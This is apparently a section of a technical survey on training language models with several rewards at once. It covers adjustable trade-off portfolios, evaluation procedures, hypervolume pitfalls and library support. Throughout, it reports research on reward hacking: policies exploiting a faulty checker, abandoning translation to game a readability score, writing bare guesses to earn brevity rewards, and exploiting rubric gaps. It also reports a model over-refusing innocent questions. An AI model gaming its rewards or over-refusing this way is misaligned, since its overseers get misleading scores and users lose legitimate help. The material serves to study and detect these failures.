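2. **Train only where necessary.** The best possible score is a convex function of the weights, so the score at an intermediate weighting can't exceed the corresponding average of the best scores on either side. Suppose the developer has trained P, Q and S at helpfulness weights of 1, 0.5 and 0. The best scores at 1 and 0.5 are 0.80 and 0.60, so the best score at 0.75 is at most 0.70. P already scores 0.675 there. With a tolerance of 5%, the developer can skip that run.
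3. **Remove models that the others can replace.** With a tolerance of 10%, this would remove Q.

The upper bound on portfolio size is loose. A portfolio for d goals has at most d(2 + (6/μ) ln(1/α))^(d−1) models, where μ and α are tolerance parameters (this α is unrelated to the Dirichlet α). For such a portfolio, ε is at most 2μ, and δ depends on μ, α and the size of the rewards. For two goals with μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the bound is 556 models.

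In practice, the portfolios were much smaller. For four reward dimensions on Qwen2.5-3B, PALM started with 14,911 possible weightings, trained 11 or 12 models and kept five. For two reward dimensions and a grid of 13 weightings, it trained 6 to 13 models and kept three, so it sometimes trained as many models as there were weightings.

At the same final size, PALM's portfolios usually covered the weightings better than portfolios built from evenly spaced or random weightings. But PALM also trained extra models that it discarded, which the baselines did not. Its guarantee is relative to the best score the training method can reach, so if training is poor at every weighting, a portfolio can meet the guarantee and still contain poor models.

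### Costs and limits

All the weightings share one model's capacity. This doesn't seem to have hurt performance much with two goals, since MAESTRO matched separate runs and MO-ODPO came close to separately trained online DPO models. Control was weaker with three goals, which suggests that the task gets harder as goals are added, though He and colleagues don't compare their three-goal model with separate runs.

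Sharing one model across weightings also changes the effect of the KL penalty. A specialist is trained on its reward at full weight, while a shared model with n goals is trained on each reward at an average weight of 1/n if the weights come from a symmetric distribution. The same β therefore restrains the behaviour common to all weightings n times as strongly. Lee and colleagues suggest dividing β by n, which improved their trade-offs. Those runs also let the model move further from the reference in another way, which may explain some of the improvement.

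A model can handle some weightings that were left out of training. MOC was trained on eleven weightings, including both extremes, and kept the rewards in the right order on four sets of new ones. The new weightings all lay between ones used in training, so this tested only interpolation. New goals are harder. Lee and colleagues trained a model to balance one pair of goals and tested it on another. Its rewards covered a range four to five times as wide as the starting model's and traced most of a trade-off curve, but both pairs included helpfulness.

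Training rewards only the average, so any single response may not follow the weights. Kendall's tau doesn't test whether single responses follow them, and it doesn't measure how far the rewards move. A model whose helpfulness rises only from 0.50 to 0.51 as the weight on helpfulness goes from 0 to 1 can still get a perfect tau, so developers should also check the size of the change.

The weights control reward scores, which may not measure the qualities they are named after. On one chat dataset, models with a high harmlessness weight refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yoghurt. The harmlessness reward model scored these refusals highly, while a second reward model not used in training penalized them.

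Users also have trouble stating weights, since they can't tell from a helpfulness weight of 0.75 how an answer will read. Estimating the weights from a user's choices between responses means the user doesn't have to state them, but it takes data from every user, and those choices can be noisy or change over time. A few presets with sample answers are easier to understand, though spacing their weights evenly is a poor way to choose them. In one example from Kim and colleagues, the answer at equal weights was almost identical to the answer at one extreme, while weights of 0.70 and 0.30 gave a clearly different one.

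### When a fixed trade-off is better

A fixed trade-off suits a product that needs only one balance between the objectives, especially if the developer can find that balance by comparing a few models. It also reduces testing, because each weighting an adjustable model offers is another version of its behaviour to test.

Requirements shouldn't be adjustable. If safety has an adjustable weight, anyone who can set that weight can lower it. Gupta and colleagues asked their models how to use a fake identity to get a job at a bank. The prompt-conditioned reinforcement learning baseline explained how to make a fake CV when the helpfulness weight was 0.8, and refused when it was 0.2. For the coding assistant, passing the tests and refusing dangerous requests should be fixed requirements, while the user could choose the level of detail.

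An adjustable model is also pointless if the goals hardly conflict. A developer can check this before training by scoring pairs of responses from the starting model and counting how often two reward models prefer the same one. For harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, Lee and colleagues found that the reward models agreed on only 26% of pairs, so there was a large trade-off to control. For faithfulness and one measure of summary quality, agreement was 44%, close to the 50% expected from unrelated scores. With these two goals, MAESTRO gave nearly identical summaries at every weighting, and even separate runs differed only slightly.

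There is still little evidence on how well adjustable trade-offs work in large reasoning models. The main experiments with MO-ODPO, MOC and MAESTRO used small models, chat or summary tasks, and responses of at most 128 tokens. A developer training a larger model on long maths or coding tasks should start with a fixed balance between objectives and add adjustable weights only for style goals on which users clearly differ.

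## Measuring the trade-offs and finding what went wrong

Training on several rewards at once can raise the total reward while making the model worse. To detect this, a developer has to test each goal separately, using measures that training didn't use, and compare the results with those of the starting model and of models trained on one goal alone.

### An evaluation procedure

1. **Choose the tests before training.** Give each objective a set of new prompts and a measure other than its training reward, such as hidden unit tests or a different judge model. Add a few abilities that no reward covers.
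2. **Test the starting model** with the same prompts, length limits and sampling settings as all the later models.
3. **Train a single-objective run for each goal** from the same checkpoint and at matched compute. If the rewards score the same response, keep the prompts, rollouts and steps, and set the other weights to zero. If an empty answer would earn the reward, keep a basic requirement that rules it out.
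4. **Train the combined run**, and pick its checkpoint on validation prompts rather than on the final test.
5. **Repeat the runs with at least three seeds**, the random numbers that determine the order of the prompts and the sampled rollouts.
6. **Report a separate score for every objective**, with its change from the starting model.

When a model trains on several domains, "matched compute" can mean equal training on one domain or equal training in total. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on office tasks, code repair and terminal work. After the same number of office tasks, the mixed run's best score on an office benchmark was 80.3%, compared with 76.5% for the office-only run. This suggests that the other tasks helped, but the mixed run had also used compute on them. To compare total compute, the researchers measured the mixed run against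 all three single-task runs combined, and the mixed run reached a higher average score with fewer updates.

Detecting a small difference between methods requires training each one with several seeds. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one point and each method has three seeds, the methods' mean scores must differ by about 2.3 points before a 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero.

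A small test set also adds uncertainty. In *To Mix or To Merge*, the joint run beat the maths specialist by 3.0 points on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. The differences on individual problems ranged from −23 to +50 points. The 95% interval for the average difference is roughly −3 to +10 points, so the lead could be due to chance.

### Why the training rewards can't serve as the test

Training reinforces whatever scores well, including responses that score well by mistake. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a small controlled experiment with a faulty checker. During GRPO, the share of responses the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Anyone watching only the reward would have thought the run was successful. All five seeds showed this pattern, although 56% of the starting checkpoint's responses already exploited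 the checker, which probably sped up the decline.

Testing on new prompts doesn't solve the problem if the same judge scores the answers. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with a cheap judge model. Every 20 steps, they also had a stronger judge grade the model's answers to a separate benchmark. Both judges' scores rose until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then fell from 31.2% to about 28%, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. If the stronger judge were always too strict, its scores would be lower throughout, but that wouldn't explain the fall. The stronger judge costs 20 times as much, so it is practical for periodic checks but not for scoring every rollout.

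### How much of each specialist's gain survives

These invented test scores for the coding assistant are out of 100. Each specialist score comes from the run trained on that goal alone.

| Goal | Starting model | Specialist | Combined model | Change from start | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 60 | 72 | 71 | +11 | 92% |
| Factuality | 70 | 78 | 64 | −6 | −75% |
| Conciseness | 40 | 80 | 78 | +38 | 95% |
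| Working code | 50 | 62 | 59 | +9 | 75% |
| Average | 55 | 73 | 68 | +13 | 72% |

The last column is

share = (combined − start) / (specialist − start)

The average rises by 13 points, but the combined model is less factual than before training. The average hides this loss because conciseness had the most room to improve. A share between 0 and 100% means the model improved less than the specialist did, and a negative share means it got worse than it was before training.

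The same calculation works for the joint runs in the two controlled comparisons described earlier. The first column of results is from *To Mix or To Merge*, and the other two are from *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 116% | 122% | 132% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (code) | 67% | 110% | 104% |
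| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 98% | 78% | 131% |
| IFBench (instructions) | 108% | 51% | 71% |
| BFCL v3 (tool use) | 118% | 89% | 111% |

In all three cases, the joint run's overall average was within two points of the specialists' average, but the shares show that instruction following lost up to half of its possible gain.

The share is unreliable when the specialist improved very little. On Humanity's Last Exam, the science specialist in the first study gained 0.5 points and the joint run gained 1.4, which gives a share of 280%. Developers should also report the change in points.

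### What hypervolume and Pareto plots hide

If one set of models dominates another, it always has the larger hypervolume. *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) notes that no other common measure guarantees this. Hypervolume is less reliable for comparing sets when neither dominates the other.

For helpfulness and concision, the three versions of the assistant scored (0.8, 0.3) for P, (0.6, 0.6) for Q and (0.3, 0.8) for S. Suppose one method produced P and S, and another produced only Q.

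| Reference point and scale | P and S | Q alone |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| (0, 0), with every score squared | 0.107 | 0.130 |

Moving the **reference point** reverses the ranking, because a distant point favours extreme models. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) gives a similar example and reports that researchers haven't agreed on how to set the point. For example, *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) sets it below the lowest score on each objective by a tenth of that objective's range. For P, Q and S, this puts the point at (0.25, 0.25), and Q ranks first by a wide margin. Whatever the rule, the developer should fix the point before seeing the results and check whether another reasonable choice changes the ranking.

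**Scaling** matters less if it is linear. Stretching an objective's range, along with the reference point, multiplies every hypervolume by the same constant, as *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs* (2023) points out, so the ranking doesn't change. A nonlinear transformation can reverse the ranking, as squaring does in the table, and passing reward-model scores through a logistic function could too.

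Noise tends to raise hypervolume because the calculation keeps the best points. Suppose a developer tests Q three times and gets (0.65, 0.55), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.55, 0.65). If the developer counts these results as three models, their hypervolume is 0.415, 15% more than Q alone. Retesting the apparent front on new prompts removes much of this increase.

More than three objectives are hard to plot. Showing four objectives two at a time takes six charts, and such charts can mislead even with three objectives. A model that scores (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) looks beaten in every chart if the other models score (0.7, 0.7, 0), (0.7, 0, 0.7) and (0, 0.7, 0.7), although none of them dominates it by beating it on all three objectives. Dominance also becomes rarer as objectives are added. If scores are independent and random, the chance that one of two models dominates the other is 1/2 with two objectives but only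 1/8 with four. With this many objectives, a table of changes from the starting model is easier to read than any plot.

### A loss the benchmarks missed

The jointly trained model in *To Mix or To Merge* matched the specialists on standard benchmarks but became much worse at checking its own reasoning. The researchers had each model judge its own responses in two tests. In one, the model saw only the final answer and judged whether it was correct. In the other, it saw only the reasoning and judged whether that reasoning could support a correct answer. The scores are averages over maths, code, science and instruction following.

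| Model | Judging the answer | Judging the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 71.8 | 83.3 |
| Joint run | 73.9 | 58.1 |
| Weight merging | 80.6 | 82.3 |
| Distillation | 78.9 | 81.0 |

The five specialists scored between 77.0 and 91.1 on judging the reasoning, so the decline seems to come from training on the domains together. The largest drop was on instruction following, from 72.3 to 27.5, and the smallest was on maths, from 91.8 to 86.2.

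The cause is less clear. The researchers suggest that a judge accepts a sensible plan and misses mistakes in carrying it out. That can't explain most of the drop on instruction following. The joint model followed about 94% of these prompts correctly, so if the score is the share of right verdicts, most of its errors must have been rejections of good responses. The scoring also counted any reply without a readable verdict as a rejection, so the joint model may have become less likely to give its verdict in the required format. Each test used only one prompt wording, and trying others would help settle this.

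### How models exploit combined rewards

With several rewards, a policy can raise the total by giving up the hardest goal. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Training a Llama model with GRPO raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. The model eventually stopped writing Japanese, and one of its outputs, a simple English sentence, scored 0.99 for readability. A separate judge preferred the trained model to the original only 35.6% of the time.

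The readability reward varied more, so it dominated the sum. Normalizing each reward separately brought the win rate to 68.8%. The correlation between each reward and the final advantage can help reveal this kind of imbalance. When two unrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 are added, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first would have little effect on training.

Putting rewards on equal scales isn't enough when one is much easier to earn. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on maths with two rewards, each 0 or 1: one for a correct answer and one for using fewer than 200 tokens. The table shows the share of problems with at least one correct answer in four attempts.

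| Training reward | Problems solved | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Equal sum | 22.0% | 9 |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity | 21.3% | 9 |
| Each reward normalized separately | 21.7% | 9 |
| Paid only if correct and brief | 21.9% | 9 |
| Correctness, with a bonus for correct and brief | 58.1% | 175 |

In the four middle rows, the model learned to write only a guess. The last of these rows shows a risk of conditioned rewards. A correct long answer received no reward, so the model had no reason to keep working through problems. The bonus version avoids this the same way the conditioned length reward described earlier does.

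Li and colleagues also tried a deliberately flawed reward for negative answers, and giving it a low weight protected some models but not others. At a weight of 0.1, the 4B model still solved 61.6% of problems, but the 1.7B model fell to 4.0% and gave negative answers almost every time.

Liu and colleagues saw much smaller losses with a 4,000-token limit, which leaves room to solve many problems. The two goals conflicted much more here because the 200-token limit is shorter than the typical correct solution.

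Rubrics combine many small rewards, and a policy can exploit what they leave out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with an accurate judge. Three stronger judges compared the trained model with the starting model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when judging without it.

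On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for checking for errors or unwanted content. This probably encouraged longer answers, but the researchers didn't test that by changing the rubrics, and they trained each configuration only once.

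### Whether more rewards reduce exploitation

A penalty aimed at a known exploit usually helps. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) reports that extra rewards reduced two targeted exploits in medical question answering without much loss of accuracy. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a fixed penalty for detected cheating let true performance recover. Removing examples of cheating from the fine-tuning data also kept cheating near zero for the whole run. Both methods require a way to recognize cheating.

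General methods for making the reward harder to exploit have worked less well. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the scores of four judge models, but the policy learned to produce responses that all four accepted. Yang and colleagues removed a random part of each rubric at every step. On science questions, the stronger judge's score still fell late in training, but by 16.4 points instead of 21.5. When Li and colleagues tried the same method on a sum of three rewards (correctness, brevity and negative answers), the model exploited the two easier ones.

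New exploits can also appear as old ones disappear. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) therefore describes a method that adds penalties during training as it finds new exploits. With these penalties, quality kept improving for longer than with the reward model alone. Retraining the reward model on the same exploits didn't prevent them. The method can only penalize behaviour that has already appeared.

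The clearest measurements of such shifts come from the rubric runs by Wang and colleagues on Qwen3.5-4B. Rewriting the rubrics during training reduced the share of response pairs that the reward misranked from 34.0% to 29.7%. But it raised the share that tied at a low score from 12.0% to 13.3%, because some new criteria were too hard. This increase was smaller than the drop in misranked pairs, so most of the improvement remained.

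### Diagnosing a failed run

A collapse in reward can have different causes. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on four kinds of task in rotation, with one kind per update. The reward for office tasks fell to zero at step 25, and tool calls began to fail. A run from the same checkpoint with all four kinds in every batch stayed stable. The researchers suspect that three updates on other tasks had moved the policy too far from the policy that had generated the office rollouts. But office rewards had also collapsed repeatedly in an earlier stage, when a lenient judge was giving credit for invalid tool calls, a problem that stricter checks fixed.

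The safest way to confirm a cause is to return to the last good checkpoint and change only one thing. Developers should also read some of the highest-scoring rollouts. In an early mixed run, Zhang and colleagues found that 12% of all rollouts on feature-writing tasks, and 43% of those that earned a reward, copied leaked reference code.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
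| An easy reward rises first, and the main one stalls or falls | The easy reward decides groups in which the main one ties, or its scale is larger | Correlate each reward with the advantage, and train briefly on the easy reward alone to see what shortcut appears | Pay the easy reward only as a bonus for meeting the main goal; normalize separately if scale is the cause |
| A reward never moves | Nearly all rollouts get the same score, or the checker is broken | Count the groups in which it varies, and run the checker on known good and bad answers | Fix the checker, or use easier prompts, partial credit or fine-tuning |
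| Late collapse of one or all rewards | Outdated rollouts, updates that are too large, or an exploit that stopped working | Plot entropy, tool errors and the age of the rollouts, then rerun from the last good checkpoint | Mix domains in every batch, discard old rollouts, and try a small KL penalty |
| One domain lags behind its specialist | Too few prompts, or interference | Compare the two at the same number of prompts from that domain | Train longer or raise its share; for interference, use a KL penalty, gradient surgery or a specialist |
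| One benchmark drops to almost zero while related ones hold | The answer format changed | Read the failed answers and grade them by hand | Reward the format, or correct the grader |
| Scores rise while judged quality falls | The policy is exploiting the judge or gaps in the rubric | Have a stronger judge grade the same responses with and without the rubric | Use a better judge, add penalties for what is missing, and go back to the checkpoint where independent scores peaked |

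## What current software covers and what a general toolkit would need

Three open-source libraries can already train a model on several rewards with GRPO or GDPO: TRL (from Hugging Face), verl (begun at ByteDance) and NeMo RL (from NVIDIA). They collect and combine the scores, but the developer still has to write the rewards, set the priorities and notice when one goal suffers. In September 2025, Lu and colleagues wrote that they knew of no unified toolkit that could guide training automatically for an arbitrary set of objectives. The documentation of these three libraries doesn't describe one either.

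### What the libraries offer

| | TRL | verl | NeMo RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying rewards | A list of functions or reward models | A function that returns named scores | An environment that returns named scores |
| Weights | One per reward, equal by default | One per reward with GDPO, equal by default | The environment guide gives no weight setting |
| Normalizing each reward separately | Optional | Optional | Optional |
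| Matching prompts to rewards | A function returns no score for prompts outside its domain | The function receives a label for each prompt's source | A task name sends each prompt to an environment |
| Tracking each reward | Logs its mean and standard deviation | Keeps named scores with the batch | Keeps named scores with the batch |

According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* guide, TRL by default adds the rewards before normalizing them, uses no KL penalty, and averages the loss over all tokens, which gives domains with long responses more influence. TRL also calls each reward function separately, without passing it the other scores, so a length reward that depends on correctness has to check correctness itself. Such conditions are easier to write in verl and NeMo RL, where the same code can score every goal.

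Routing depends on labels that the developer writes, and mistakes are easy to miss. The TRL guide's example labels its programming prompts "code", but the reward function checks for "coding" and so never scores them. A developer who copied the example would train the model on maths alone.

NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL* gives an example with one dataset of four prompts and another of eight. With the default loader, no shuffling and four prompts per step, the first batch comes entirely from the first dataset and the next two from the second, so the model trains on the datasets sequentially rather than jointly. Separate loaders fill half of each batch from each dataset, but they repeat the smaller dataset twice as often as the larger one. The guide also says in one place that NeMo RL supports several environments at once and in another that it supports only one, so developers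 should test the routing before a long run.

NVIDIA's *Environments for GRPO Training* says that NeMo RL sums the named scores for GRPO and keeps them separate for GDPO. A developer can multiply a score by a weight before returning it, but this works only for GRPO, since GDPO's normalization cancels the weight.

NVIDIA's *DLER GDPO*, the project page for GDPO, offers code for all three libraries, but an implementation can differ from the published formula. The formula's batch step counts every response equally, while verl's source code counts every token equally. For example, a batch might have two responses, one of 100 tokens with a combined advantage of 1 and one of 900 tokens with −1. Counting responses equally leaves both advantages unchanged. Counting tokens equally gives a mean of −0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so the advantages become 3 and −0.33. The batch step then does more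 than rescale the advantages, and its effect depends on response length. If Jiang and colleagues used code like this, it could help explain why removing the batch step changed their results so much.

Scoring failures can also look like bad responses. verl can stop a scoring call that takes too long and give the response a reward of 0. An example in Ding's *Reward Loop*, a guide to verl's scoring code, also returns 0 when the judge's reply doesn't end in a number. These zeros add noise, so developers should count them separately.

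NVIDIA's companion library NeMo Gym reports an average for each goal. NVIDIA's *Multi-Reward Verification* illustrates this with an agent that looks up the weather. The agent's total reward is 2.6 out of 3, with 0.8 for the right call, 1.0 for valid arguments and 0.8 for format. The three rewards overlap, since a correct call nearly always has valid arguments.

All these options combine scores. The guides don't describe gradient surgery, floors or rules that adapt the weights, but developers can add some of these themselves. For example, TRL passes the trainer's current state to each reward function, verl accepts new ways of computing advantages, and a custom loader in NeMo RL can read recent rewards and change the mix of prompts.

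### What the main methods have covered

In this table, "both" means verifiable and judged rewards. A dash in the last column means that public code is unconfirmed.

| Method | Goals trained together | Kind of reward | Largest model | Rewards share a prompt | Public code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 2–3 | Verifiable | 7B | Yes | Yes |
| CorrGRPO | 2–7 | Mostly verifiable | 8B | Yes | – |
| Gradient-based and hypervolume rules | 3 | Verifiable | 8B | Yes | Yes |
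| Saturation-aware reweighting | 2 | Verifiable | 7B | Yes | – |
| DVAO | 2 | Verifiable | 8B | Yes | – |
| Meta's CGPO | 5 domains | Both | 70B | Partly | – |
| Modular Gradient Surgery | 2–3 domains | Both | 8B | No | – |
| OSOL | 4 domains | Verifiable, plus a chat score | 30B | No | – |
| Joint training, merging and distillation (controlled comparisons) | 5 domains | Verifiable | 8B | No | – |
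| SMOPD | 2 | Verifiable, or two reward models | 7B | Yes | – |
| MOPO | 2–3 | Preference data | 7B | Yes | – |
| RACO | 2 | Preference data | 8B | Yes | – |
| MOC | 2–3 | Reward models | 7B | Yes | – |
| MAESTRO | 2 | Reward models | 7B | Yes | – |

Only CorrGRPO used more than three rewards on the same response, and in that experiment all seven rewards described the same program. Developers can't cover many goals by trying every weighting, because in steps of 0.1 there are 286 weightings for four goals and 92,378 for ten.

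Few experiments have mixed verifiable and judged rewards on the same response. Modular Gradient Surgery and OSOL used them on different prompts, so no group of responses was scored on both. Meta's CGPO used both on one response, but combined them through a condition rather than a weighted sum. Some factuality experiments combined a claim checker with a judge, using a few hand-picked weightings. No experiment in the table covered all four of the coding assistant's goals.

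The methods also lack a common test. The comparison table in Paunova's survey covers 14 methods, but no benchmark appears in it more than twice, which is too little overlap to rank them. Paunova does conclude that multi-objective methods consistently beat single-objective ones when goals conflict.

### Why results don't carry over to new goals

The same weights and rule can have different effects on another set of rewards, partly because rewards differ in density. In tool calling, GDPO taught a 1.5B model the right format in one study but almost never did in another that used the same two rewards. Difficulty also matters. Rewarding correctness and brevity reduced accuracy only slightly with a 4,000-token limit, but with a 200-token limit the model learned to guess.

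The effect of correlation is easy to calculate. Suppose two rewards have equal weights and GDPO has given them the same standard deviation. If the correlation between them is ρ, each reward's correlation with their sum is

√((1 + ρ) / 2)

This is 0.71 for unrelated rewards, 0.95 when ρ is 0.8, and 0.32 when ρ is −0.8. A reward's influence on training therefore depends on the other rewards in the set.

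For the coding assistant, suppose helpfulness and test results are uncorrelated, so each has a correlation of 0.71 with their sum. If the developer adds a reward for detail that has a correlation of 0.8 with helpfulness and none with the tests, the sum's correlation with helpfulness rises to 0.84 and its correlation with the tests falls to 0.47. The tests now count for less even though their weight is the same, so a weighting tuned for two goals may need retuning when a third is added.

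Training on one objective can help or hurt performance on another, depending on the starting model. Instruction-following training made one Qwen model much worse at tool use and another slightly better.

### What a general toolkit would have to do

A toolkit for unfamiliar goals would have to measure the rewards, predict conflicts, choose a way to combine the scores, respect the developer's priorities and report any losses.

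Measuring the rewards is the easiest of these. TRL's logs include each reward's average and spread, but not its correlation with the others or the share of groups in which it varies. A toolkit could calculate both from the scores it already has, with little extra computation. The tool-calling runs by Liu and colleagues generated 204,800 rollouts (100 steps of 512 prompts with four rollouts each), so scoring 300 groups before training would add 0.6% to that total. Measuring noise is harder to automate because it can require human judgements.

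Methods for predicting conflicts are much less developed. Scoring pairs of responses shows how often two rewards disagree, but not whether training can satisfy both. Gradients are an unreliable guide, since one domain can harm another even when their gradients look unrelated. Short training runs measure these effects more directly. With ten domains, ten short runs, each trained on one domain and tested on all of them, would show all 90 effects of one domain on another. But they could miss effects that take longer to appear or that involve three or more domains. To test such predictions, researchers would need to make them for many sets of goals and compare them with full runs.

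Existing work offers a choice of combination rules and some guidance on when each one fits, but it lacks a selection procedure that works on new goals. Trying each rule briefly could mislead. In the maths runs by Liu and colleagues, for example, a 100-step trial would have missed both the smallest model's recovery in correctness and its later decline with GRPO.

The developer has to set the priorities, because two companies could use identical rewards and reasonably want different models. A toolkit could have the developer specify which goals are requirements, what level each must reach and how much loss is acceptable, then turn the answers into conditions, floors and weights. Methods for handling each of these exist, but the libraries leave the translation to the developer.

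Lu and colleagues call their two weighting rules a toolkit, but one of them, the hypervolume rule, would be hard to use with many goals. Their algorithm's running time grows in proportion to nᵏ⁻² log n, where n is the number of stored checkpoints and k is the number of goals. With 100 checkpoints, going from three goals to ten multiplies the running time by 10¹⁴. An approximation would avoid most of that computation, but their experiments used only three goals, so they don't show how well the rule works with more.

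TRL and NeMo Gym already report a separate average for each reward, which partly solves the problem of showing when the model gets worse at a goal. A general toolkit would also have to compare the trained model with the starting model and the specialists, and warn the developer of any decline. The developer would still have to supply an independent test for each new goal.

### Whether a general method is possible

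Some results suggest that one method could work for many sets of goals. GDPO uses the same formula for tool calling, maths and code, and outperformed GRPO on most measures in all three. Lu and colleagues argue that hand-written rules for combining rewards don't generalize to new goals, so training itself should determine the weights. Their gradient-based rule needs no preset weights, and it improved the trade-off between goals when used with three reinforcement learning algorithms. Automatic search may also need fewer runs than there are possible weightings, since PALM trained about a dozen models to cover thousands of them.

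However, most of these methods needed adjustment for each task. In maths, Liu and colleagues got better accuracy by rewriting the length reward by hand than by lowering its weight. RACO used different correction strengths for different models. In MAESTRO's tests, the fixed setting that worked best for one pair of goals was the worst for another.

The hypervolume rule needed tuning too, so Lu and colleagues tried several formulas for scaling the rewards and kept the most stable one. With REINFORCE, equal weights produced larger reward multipliers but worse results than the other two weightings, and the researchers concluded that the rule needs careful calibration.

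The evidence favors the view that each set of goals needs its own tuning over the view that one formula with fixed settings can work for all of them. But software could do much of that tuning by measuring the rewards, running short trials and checking the results against the developer's priorities. The existing experiments leave this possibility open, because they mostly test one rule at a time on goals that the rule's developers chose.

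A fair test would fix the toolkit's procedure in advance and apply it to perhaps ten new sets of goals. Some should have more than three rewards per response, and some should mix test results with judged scores. For each set, experts would tune a run by hand using the same total computation, including trial runs. If the toolkit matched the experts' results on most sets without breaking the stated priorities, a general method would be practical.
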